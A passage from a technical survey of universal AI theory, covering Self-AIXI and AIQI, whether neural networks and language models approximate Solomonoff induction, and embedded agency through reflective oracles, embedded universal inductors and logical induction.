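where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It chooses the best action for the current step only, and predicts its later actions instead of optimising them.

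Suppose going left gives a reward of 0.3, while going right leads to a second choice where right gives 1 and left gives nothing. If the agent predicts that it would choose correctly half the time, it values going right at 0.5, so it goes right. At the second choice, it goes right again and gets the reward of 1. With repetition, it predicts its own behaviour more accurately, and its estimate of the value of going right at the first choice rises towards 1. The agent has learned a two-step plan without searching two steps ahead.

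But if the agent initially predicts that it will choose correctly only 20% of the time after going right, it estimates that going right is worth 0.2. It therefore always goes left and never discovers that it would have chosen correctly. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but their proof assumes, roughly, that Self-AIXI's shortfall relative to AIXI is not much larger after the actions it avoids than after those it takes. They conjecture that this is true except in unusual cases.

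In a small set of experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and tied with it in two. Both approximations made predictions with context trees and estimated the value of actions with Monte Carlo tree search.

### Predicting returns

Yegon Kim and Juho Lee go further in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by removing the model of the environment. Their agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), predicts only its return, the total reward over a fixed number of future steps, with later rewards counting for less. It predicts the return for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random.

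A return is known only after its last reward has arrived. If returns cover four steps, the return starting at step 20 is still unknown at step 21. AIQI therefore uses several predictors in turn. The one for step 21 learns from the returns starting at steps 17, 13, 9 and so on, which are all complete by then.

AIQI is the first model-free agent proven to be asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal in general environments. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, a designer can choose settings so that, with probability 1, the agent's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value. AIXI cannot meet this standard for $\varepsilon$ below 0.25, because it never acts at random.

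The proof requires a "grain of truth", which means that the agent's hypotheses must include the correct one. AIXI also needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses, but the condition is harder for AIQI to satisfy because its returns depend on its own future actions, which depend on its predictor. The predictor must therefore contain a correct description of the results of using that same predictor. If it mixes all computable hypotheses, the mixture is not computable, so the true description may be missing. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) addresses the corresponding problem for Self-AIXI by using reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Kim and Lee also use reflective oracles, so the AIQI in the theorem cannot be run as an actual program.

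The theorem also requires much more than the experiments provide. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before and the tolerance is 0.1, it requires returns that cover 66 steps, at least 1,000 levels of precision, 104 predictors and at most one random action in a thousand. With four possible actions, the proof's argument applies only once the error in the agent's probabilities for future events is below about 10<sup>−141</sup>. This bound is very cautious, and AIQI may learn much sooner, but the theorem does not establish how soon.

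Like the exploring agents described earlier, AIQI can fall into traps. It can also misjudge actions when it learns from another agent's experience. Suppose pressing button 1 four times in a row gives a reward of 1, starting with another button gives 0.3, and starting with button 1 but then pressing something else gives nothing. If AIQI learns from an agent that completed the sequence in only 15% of its attempts, it will value starting with button 1 at 0.15 and choose another button. An agent with a model of the environment could work out that finishing the sequence gives a reward of 1. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even when AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same history.

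They also use their method of proof to show that Self-AIXI, if it sometimes acts at random, is asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal without the assumption that Catt and colleagues needed, although it still needs a grain of truth. In the two-choice example, random actions would occasionally take the agent to the second choice, and it could then learn what it does there.

### How AIQI compares with MC-AIXI-CTW

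Kim and Lee built a computable version, AIQI-CTW, which predicts returns with context trees. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the eight small tasks from the original tests, running each program eight times with different random seeds. Given the same computing time, AIQI-CTW earned more reward on all three, mainly because it does not need to search before each move.

They gave MC-AIXI-CTW far fewer resources than it had needed for near-optimal play in the original tests, to keep the running time manageable:

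| Task | MC-AIXI-CTW, original tests | MC-AIXI-CTW, new comparison | AIQI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 cycles, 5,000 simulations | 10,000 cycles, 200 simulations | 100,000 cycles |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 cycles, 250 simulations | 10,000 cycles, 200 simulations | 100,000 cycles |
| 4×4 grid | 25,000 cycles, 500 simulations | 10,000 cycles, 40 simulations | 100,000 cycles |

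The comparison is therefore good evidence that AIQI-CTW makes better use of limited computation, but not that it eventually plays better. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. Their settings for AIQI-CTW were also far from those in the theorem: the returns covered at most 12 steps and had at most 13 levels of precision.

A forum post by the developer of an open-source library gives some informal support for the difference in speed. *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (Noah, 2026) reports that the library's AIQI-CTW runs 5 to 10 times faster than its MC-AIXI-CTW. But the library's MC-AIXI-CTW, which is written in Rust, runs 70 to 140 times faster than the Python version that Kim and Lee used. On these figures, rewriting MC-AIXI-CTW saved more time than switching to AIQI-CTW.

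### Would these agents work on larger tasks?

So far there is only weak evidence that programs based on AIXI would perform well on larger problems. Kuhn poker has only six possible deals, yet MC-AIXI-CTW needed five million cycles to play it well. Veness and colleagues note that the number of probabilities their agent has to learn grows with the number of distinct contexts. The agent keeps separate counts for two contexts that differ in one relevant bit, even if a person would see them as nearly the same situation.

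Sensory data would make this much worse. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 10,000 bits, so a 96-bit context would cover less than 1% of it. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real-world images or sound.

The epidemic simulation has an enormous number of states, which the agent described by choosing from questions that people had written for the task. It failed where those questions left something out. This is a reasonable way to build a useful agent, but it is weak evidence for AIXI's central idea that a general prior over programs can replace knowledge about a particular task.

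AIQI avoids the computation that search requires, but it still needs experience to learn. AIQI-CTW uses the same kind of context trees, and each of its predictors learns from only a fraction of the returns, so a longer horizon leaves each one with less data. A better predictor might help, and AIQI's definition allows any Bayesian mixture that satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. Noah's library lets users replace the context trees with other models, including neural networks, but the published benchmarks for AIQI use context trees on small games.

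## Is training a large neural network a limited form of universal prediction?

The context trees in these agents can learn only patterns that depend on a few recent bits or on questions that people have written. Neural networks can learn many more kinds of pattern, and the largest ones, language models, predict text on almost any subject. Some researchers argue that training such a network is a practical way to approximate Solomonoff's predictor, which averages over all programs and gives more weight to shorter ones.

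### From log loss to a mixture of programs

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives probability $p$ to the token that comes next, its log loss is $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the loss is 1 bit when $p$ is 1/2 and 3 bits when $p$ is 1/8. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average loss.

Of the three programs in the first section, one prints 0 forever, one alternates 0 and 1, and one prints a single 0 and then 1 forever. Their probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose we pick a program at random 1,000 times with these probabilities and train a network on the outputs. About 500 of the sequences begin with 01, and of these about 300 continue with 0 and 200 with 1. After seeing 01, the network therefore has the lowest loss if it predicts 0 with probability 0.6. A Bayesian who knew all three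 programs would make the same prediction, but the network can learn it from the outputs alone, without being given the programs or Bayes' rule.

This holds for any mixture of sources $\xi$. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to a sequence $x$, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\big[-\log_2 \rho(x)\big] = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ is the loss that no predictor can avoid, because the data are partly random. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's predictions are from the mixture's. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the best possible network predicts exactly as the mixture does.

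The last step is to use random programs on a universal machine as the sources. If coin flips determine each program, the mixture is the Solomonoff prior. Computers can't generate data from this mixture exactly, because some programs run forever, but they can generate data from a limited version that uses only programs of at most $L$ bits that run for at most $s$ steps and print at most $n$ symbols. As these limits grow, this version approaches the Solomonoff prior.

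Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues set out this argument in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) and proved that data generated this way have the right distribution in the limit. The conclusion about the network also assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds this representation. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic, and ran experiments to test how close real networks come to universal prediction.

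### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues generated random programs in a simple language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps, and kept up to 256 symbols of output. Most random programs do nothing interesting, so the researchers changed the probabilities of the instructions, which made interesting programs 137 times more common. They proved that such a change keeps the prior universal under mild conditions, mainly that every program still has some chance of appearing.

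They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on 64 million sequences. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs read one symbol at a time and update a summary of what came before. Two other kinds add a stack or a tape to a recurrent network as external memory. The last kind was the transformer, the design behind most language models, which can use every earlier symbol in its input directly.

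They also trained networks on sequences generated by random context trees, to find out how close a network can get to an ideal mixture. Context tree weighting is the best possible predictor for these data. The largest transformer matched it, and the largest LSTM came close.

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the random programs, so the researchers used an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss, calculated from a shortened version of the program that generated each sequence. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, even without access to the programs. But the limit is loose, so this result does not show how close they came to the ideal.

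Some of what the networks learned carried over to other data. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs transferred best to the context-tree sequences. But when the sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256, the transformers failed. The failure is consistent with the argument, because training rewarded predictions only for the first 256 symbols, but a predictor that had learned the program behind a sequence could have kept running it.

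### How much does a small error matter?

A real network never reaches the lowest possible loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much of the ideal predictor's guarantee survives when the average loss is too high by a small amount $\eta$, so that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\rho)\le\eta$. They measure performance by $S(\mu,\rho)$, the squared difference between the network's probabilities and the true ones in environment $\mu$, added up over the whole sequence. They prove that

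$$S(\mu,\rho) \le 1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

where $w_\mu$ is the weight of $\mu$ in the mixture and 1.1 is a rounded constant. The exact mixture has only the logarithmic term. For the Solomonoff prior, $w_\mu$ is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the limit on the error is of order

$$K(\mu) + \eta\,2^{K(\mu)}$$

The ideal predictor's error grows at most in proportion to the complexity of the environment, while an approximate predictor's error may grow exponentially with it. Suppose an environment has a weight of one in a million in the mixture, and the network's loss is too high by 0.01 bits per sequence. The upper limit on error is then about 14 for the exact mixture and about 11,000 for the network.

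Li and Teng also prove that this bound is tight up to a constant factor, for infinitely many environments. The proof uses an opening string that almost never occurs in the training data but always occurs in one environment. Suppose the string has a probability of one in a million, and a network predicts perfectly except for the 10,000 bits after the string, which it guesses at random. This adds at most 10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits to the average loss, so the fault would hardly affect training. In the environment where the string always occurs, each guess adds 1/2 to the error, for a total of 5,000.

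The picture is very different on average. If we draw environments with the same probabilities as in training, the network's expected error exceeds the exact mixture's by at most

$$(\ln 2)\,\eta$$

which is about 0.007 in the example. A network can therefore do almost perfectly on a broad benchmark and still fail in a rare environment. Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain why language models do well on average but badly in some unusual cases. The theorem shows only that such failures are possible, since an actual network's errors may be spread more evenly.

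A further theorem covers tests that differ from the training data. If no environment is more than $C$ times as common in the test as it was in training, the average extra error, compared with the best mixture for the test, is at most

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

For a family of tasks that makes up one millionth of the training data, with $\eta$ = 0.01, this comes to about 7,600. If the developers raise the family's share to 1% and the network fits the new data equally well, the figure falls to about 9. This supports the common practice of adding data for important but rare tasks.

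The theorem also weakens the earlier conclusion that prediction still works after a change of universal machine. If switching machines changes program lengths by at most $c$ bits, the exact predictor's average error rises by an amount of order $c$. For an approximate predictor, the increase can be of order $c + 4^c\eta$, where $4^c$ is about a million when $c$ is 10.

### Are language models universal predictors?

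*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor, even though they learn from human writing rather than from the output of random programs.

Wan and Mei turn a language model into a set of programs. Arithmetic coding compresses a token that the model predicted with probability $p$ into about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Each program stores a text $x$ in this compressed form, uses the model to decompress it, and then uses the model and a random seed to write a continuation. Adding up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over the programs for all seeds gives a quantity $\overline{M}(x)$. These are only some of the programs that print $x$, so $\overline{M}(x)$ cannot exceed the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$. Training lowers the loss, which shortens the compressed text and raises $\overline{M}(x)$ towards $M(x)$. Wan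 and Mei also show that predictions based on $\overline{M}$ approximately match the model's next-token probabilities.

The weak point in the argument is the step from a "higher" $\overline{M}(x)$ to one that is "close" to $M(x)$. Suppose $x$ is the first 1,000 digits of the square root of a number that wasn't in the training data, and the model can predict each digit no better than chance. The compressed text then takes about 3,300 bits. If a 500-bit program can calculate the digits, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-500}$, while $\overline{M}(x)$ is less than $2^{-3300}$. More training would not close this gap unless the model learned to calculate square roots.

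Wan and Mei also leave out the model's length by building its parameters into the universal machine. This doesn't change the next-token predictions, but on an ordinary machine, a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters would add 112 billion bits to every program. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2025), Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues report that large models compress data very well, but do worse than standard compression programs once their parameters count toward the compressed size.

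Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue the opposite in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They start from the same formula for log loss and point out that it does not favour short programs. A network with the lowest possible loss reproduces whatever distribution its training data have. If the data come from random programs, the preference for short programs comes from the people who generated the data. This is compatible with Grau-Moya and colleagues' argument, which depends on choosing such data. Zenil and colleagues also accept Wan and Mei's construction, but say that low loss does not guarantee that $\overline{M}$ is close to $M$, which is an extra assumption.

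They tested the difference between prediction and program search on 11,250 small mechanisms, each generating a fixed sequence of bits. They chose 48 of these as targets, showed each method the first 16 bits and asked it to predict the next 64. The search methods considered every mechanism that matched the first 16 bits, but each method weighted those mechanisms differently.

| Method | Bits predicted correctly | Targets recovered exactly |
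|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 54.4% | 0 of 48 |
| Context tree weighting | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
| Search, all matches weighted equally | 74.8% | 8 of 48 |
| Search, weighted by program length | 65.4% | 5 of 48 |
| Search, weighted by one estimate of complexity | 64.3% | 13 of 48 |
| Search, weighted by another estimate of complexity | 71.7% | 18 of 48 |

The search methods did clearly better, but they were given a list of mechanisms that included the right one. The two-layer transformer was trained only on the 16 bits it was given, so it had no prior information about the possible mechanisms. Zenil and colleagues say the transformer is "not a proxy for a frontier LLM". A closer test of the argument from log loss would train a network on samples from all 11,250 mechanisms. The results also give little support to Solomonoff's weighting, since treating all matches equally gave better predictions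 than favouring short programs.

Zenil and colleagues later added measurements of 26 openly available language models with up to 35 billion parameters. They gave the models sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and compared their loss with that of a simple code that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.10 has a loss at most $\log_2 10$ = 3.32 bits higher than the code's on any sequence. After 24 digits of each model's worst sequence, the best model's loss was 4.5 bits higher than the code's, the median model's 36.5 bits higher and the worst model's 128 bits higher.

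Missing the 3.32-bit limit is weak evidence against the models, because the limit depends on the weight of 0.10. The Solomonoff prior would give the code less weight on any machine where its program is longer than about 3 bits, so it would not guarantee that limit either. Whether the gap stops growing matters more. Over 256 digits, the gap for the three best-placed models settled at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture with a smaller weight on the code, but it kept growing for three others. The measurements exclude probability given to tokens other than the three digits, which was as much as 83% for one model, and some results changed when the researchers put spaces between the digits. Larger models seemed closer to a program-weighted mixture in one family and further from it in another, so Zenil and colleagues draw no conclusion about size.

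### Objective, capacity and training

Much of this dispute comes from treating three claims as one: that log loss is the right objective, that a network can represent the ideal predictor, and that training finds it.

The claim about the objective follows from the formula for log loss, provided that the data contain the right mixture. For a language model, that mixture consists of the processes that produced its training text, weighted by how much text each one contributed. Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this an advantage because human writing is closer than random programs to the tasks that people care about. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) that learning to predict the next token across sufficiently diverse tasks amounts to learning a general method of compression.

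It is also unclear which ideal a trained network should be compared with, because Solomonoff's predictor handles one sequence at a time and has no separate training stage. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that joining a dataset into one long sequence can add irrelevant information, such as the order of the items. Young instead starts with a prior over universal machines and updates it on each training sequence, which gradually shifts weight to machines on which the data have short programs. The average extra error per sequence shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Young proves that the priors built this way are exactly the class of Solomonoff priors.

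The full Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable, so no network can represent it. A large enough network could represent the version with limits on program length and running time, but following a program for $s$ steps may require up to $s$ layers, unless the network finds shortcuts. A network must also use what it represents. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) divides a transformer's extra loss into information its internal representation has lost and information the final prediction step fails to use. Every network, whatever its size, also has sequences it cannot learn, because the earlier argument about speed priors applies to any computable predictor.

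Evidence that training finds the ideal predictor is mixed. The best evidence in favour is the transformer that matched context tree weighting, although context tree weighting is a much simpler ideal than Solomonoff's. In the same experiment, the networks with a memory tape were among the worst, probably because they did not learn to use it. Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues trained small transformers on text, images and audio, and found that the models predicted several kinds of data well but usually transferred poorly to a kind that was not in their training data.

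Li and Teng's result for finite data separates the same sources of error. The average extra prediction error of a network trained on $m$ sequences of length $n$ is at most

$$\eta_{\text{rep}} + \eta_{\text{opt}} + C\,n\,e^{-cm}$$

where $\eta_{\text{rep}}$ is how far the best parameter setting falls short of the mixture, $\eta_{\text{opt}}$ is how far training falls short of the lowest loss on its data, and the last term, with constants $C$ and $c$, is the effect of having limited data. A language model's loss does not reveal the first two, because nobody knows the entropy of human text.

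We can apply bounded optimality to a neural network by treating its design as the machine, its possible parameter settings as the programs, and low log loss as the utility. The bounded-optimal predictor for the data is then the setting with the lowest average loss. The designer searches for this setting by training the network before it is used, with no general guarantee of finding it.

### What prediction leaves out

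A predictor does not have to choose actions, and log loss includes neither the rewards nor the planning that AIXI adds to Solomonoff's method. Predicting well also does not require knowing what would happen if someone intervened. Zenil and colleagues point out that two mechanisms that produce identical observations can respond differently to an intervention, so a low loss on the observations does not show which one produced them.

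Another of their experiments measures how much it helps an agent to choose what it observes. Programs that searched for the mechanism behind a sequence started with 8 bits and received one more in each of 14 rounds. When a program added its own predictions to its evidence, its accuracy stayed at 54%. When it received a true bit from a random position, its accuracy rose to 99%, and it took about seven rounds on average to identify the mechanism. When it could ask for the bit it was least certain about, it identified every mechanism, in about five rounds on average.

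A low average prediction error also doesn't guarantee that an agent using the predictions will act well. Li and Teng's average-case theorem allows a network to be badly wrong about rare histories, because they contribute little to the total error. But an agent takes the action with the best predicted result. If the network wrongly predicts the highest reward for an unusual action, the agent will take that action whenever it can, and a history that was rare in training will become common.

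## What happens when the agent is part of the world it reasons about?

In the theories described so far, the agent's thinking takes place outside the world it is thinking about. AIXI, for example, exchanges actions and percepts with an environment, but the computation that chooses the actions is not part of that environment. A real agent is embedded. Its computation is a physical process in the environment, so a complete description of the environment has to include the agent.

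### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can simulate, and no program can compute AIXI's actions. AIXI therefore gives no weight to any environment that contains AIXI's own computation. When two AIXI agents play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is missing from both mixtures. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that the agents' predictions may never become accurate.

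A computable agent can be among its own hypotheses, but it cannot fully simulate a world that contains it. If it tries to simulate the world up to the moment of its own decision, the simulation must include an agent running the same simulation. This nesting never ends, so the agent never reaches its decision.

There are also situations in which no deterministic agent can both know what it will do and choose the option that looks best given that knowledge. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that must choose between a guaranteed reward of 1/2 and a gamble. The gamble pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the guaranteed reward in this situation, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that it will take the guaranteed reward, the gamble looks better, but if it knows that it will gamble, the guaranteed reward looks better.

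### Letting the environment run the program

One response is to ask which program would do best if the environment ran it, leaving aside how the agent reasons. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) start with bounded optimality and remove the separation between agent and environment in stages. They first let the environment read and change the agent's code and memory, then let it run the agent's computation too. This makes separate actions and percepts unnecessary, because the environment can read from and write to the agent's memory directly.

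Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's initial program and $\pi_t$ the contents of its part of the environment at step $t$. The best program of at most $L$ bits is

$$\pi^* = \operatorname*{argmax}_{|\pi_1|\le L} V(\pi_1), \qquad V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent's history so far into $\pi_t$, $u$ is the utility and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The length limit applies only to the initial program, which may grow later.

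Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the states of their eight neighbours. The agent is a square of cells, and its utility is 1 at each step as long as a pattern inside it, called its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best program is the initial arrangement of cells that keeps the heart intact longest on average. To do this, the agent might need to detect gliders and avoid them.

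The formula resembles the definition of bounded optimality, $l_{\mathrm{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l,M)$, since both pick the program with the highest expected utility from a finite set. They differ in what they take as fixed:

| | Bounded optimality | Space-time embedded intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Programs that machine $M$ can run | Initial programs of at most $L$ bits |
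| Speed and memory | Fixed by $M$ | Whatever the environment provides |
| Can outside events change the program? | No | Yes, and they can destroy it |
| What the designer supplies | $M$, a utility function and a distribution over environments | $L$, a utility function, the weights $\gamma_t$ and $\rho$ |

Bounded optimality doesn't specify which environments the designer should expect. Much more is unspecified in Orseau and Ring's formula, because $\rho$ must describe the physics of the agent's computer as well as its task. They admit that they "greatly lack insight into" $\rho$. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework has no formula for estimating $\rho$, since it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. The utility function is also harder to write, because the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur after the first step.

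The formula avoids the problem of self-prediction by evaluating every program from the outside. The best program may or may not reason about itself, depending on what works. But nobody is outside the universe to evaluate the programs, and Orseau and Ring note that the programmers are part of the environment too. An online discussion of *Embedded World-Models* includes the objection that theories built from this external viewpoint have almost no content for an agent inside the world.

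An agent that does reason about its own future versions can still go wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announces a result by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showing that, in a model based on formal logic, a naive self-modifying agent can put off an important task forever.

### Two players who predict each other

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that know each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes. They also cannot both predict correctly by some other method if their choices are definite. If the first player is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first should have chosen tails.

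*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) resolves this with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that *A Model-Free Universal AI* uses in its theorem about AIQI. A program asks the oracle whether program $P$, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below, and may answer at random if it is exactly $p$.

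The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is acceptable.

In Matching Pennies, each player asks the oracle which choice is more likely to win. If the second player chose heads with probability 0.7, the oracle's answer would lead the first player to choose heads every time. The second player would then always choose tails, which contradicts the 0.7. The only consistent solution is for both players to choose heads with probability 1/2.

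This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who use a reflective oracle in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some oracle. Some games have several equilibria. When two cars approach each other, for example, both drivers could keep left or both could keep right, and the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium they reach. The theorem assumes that all players consult the same oracle, so it does not explain how separately designed agents would agree on an equilibrium.

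### The grain of truth problem

Players usually have to learn each other's strategies. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth about each other's strategies. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

A small set is easy to find. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores higher in a single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One such set contains the strategies that cooperate until some chosen round and then defect forever, switching to permanent defection early if either player defects. A player who believes its opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response that is also in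 the set.

Adding the missing strategies one at a time does not work for larger sets. If player 1's best response is outside the set, we can add it, but this changes player 2's beliefs and may change player 2's best response. Adding player 2's new best response then changes player 1's beliefs again.

The set of strategies that can consult a reflective oracle avoids this problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows that this set includes all computable strategies and best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the whole set. The oracle provides the consistent solution that repeatedly adding strategies may never reach.

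The players do not need to know the rules of the game. If they use a form of Thompson sampling, then for any computable game and any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response approaches 1. These strategies are limit computable.

### An agent that predicts itself

Reflective oracles let an agent model other agents like itself, but a player of this kind still treats its own policy as separate from the environment. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by replacing environments with universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent predicts with a mixture

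$$\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w_\lambda\,\lambda(h)$$

where $h$ is a history of actions and percepts and $w_\lambda$ is the prior weight of $\lambda$. The agent updates these weights after each action, just as it does after each percept, so its own choices become evidence about the universe. When planning, it replaces the predictions of its own actions with the policy it is evaluating, but keeps the predictions of what follows each action.

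Suppose the agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agent gives equal weight to two universes. In the first, the other player is a copy of the agent that always makes the same choice. In the second, the other player tosses a coin. In both universes, the agent itself is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

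If the agent cooperates, the probability that the other player does too is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so cooperating is worth 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. If it defects, the other player cooperates with probability 0.25, so defecting is worth 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2, and the agent therefore cooperates. If it gave the copy a weight of 0.2, cooperating would be worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6, so it would defect.

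This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. The agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, so a causal reasoner defects whatever the weights are. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential approach partly because it gives agents new ways to reach cooperation, and partly because language models also predict by conditioning on what came before. Philosophers still dispute whether the evidential choice is rational, and neither reason resolves that dispute.

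They give a stronger argument that an agent should expect others to resemble it. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the same code can describe both. An agent whose prior favours short programs can therefore treat its own behaviour as evidence about other agents before it has observed any of them.

A universal agent of this kind faces the grain of truth problem again, since the true universe contains the agent's own predictor. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to this case and propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture over universes whose programs can use the mixture itself to make predictions. The mixture's probabilities must be consistent with the behaviour of programs that depend on them, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist.

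With a grain of truth, these agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities. The agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to that agent's beliefs about the universe, including how its own choices relate to those of others. Those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always defects may never learn how a similar agent would respond to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to prove convergence to an equilibrium based on the true relationships between agents.

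### A world bigger than the agent

Universal agents have unlimited memory, but a real embedded agent occupies only part of its world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, represent an agent as a finite machine inside an unbounded environment, such as the Game of Life, that can run any program. Because the agent has finitely many internal states, there are always patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. A larger agent can do more, but its capacity always remains smaller than the environment's.

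Lewandowski and colleagues argue that such an agent should keep learning. They measure this ability by what they call interactivity:

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity and "past" and "future" refer to the agent's observations and actions. Suppose an agent receives a random string of 1,000 bits and later repeats it. Describing the repetition from scratch takes about 1,000 bits, but describing it with the help of the past takes only a few, so interactivity is close to 1,000. An agent that always outputs 0 scores near zero because its future is simple. One that outputs fresh random bits also scores near zero, because the past does not help to predict them.

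The paper proves that the maximum interactivity depends on the agent's capacity. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the paper also defines a practical version, which compares the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of a copy that has stopped. An agent that maximises this version does worse if it stops learning. But this follows almost directly from the definition, since the two errors are equal once the agent stops. The result does not show that an agent with an ordinary task, such as sorting mail, should keep learning.

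In an experiment where the agent observed only its own actions, deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and improved with size, but the performance of networks with ReLU activations, a common nonlinear design, collapsed. Continual learning can therefore be difficult even when an agent controls everything it sees.

### Betting on unfinished computations

An embedded agent is also uncertain about computations it has not finished, including its own. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be certain of it. A person who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7.

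*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign such probabilities and improve them over time. It treats each mathematical sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day $n$ is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. Traders buy and sell shares at the current prices while a slow process publishes proofs.

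Suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stays at 30 cents for a long list of distant digits. A trader can sell one share for each digit, collecting 30 cents each time and paying out $1 about a tenth of the time. The average profit is 20 cents per share, so the total grows without limit as the trader sells more shares. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders on day $n$ grows at most as a polynomial in $n$.

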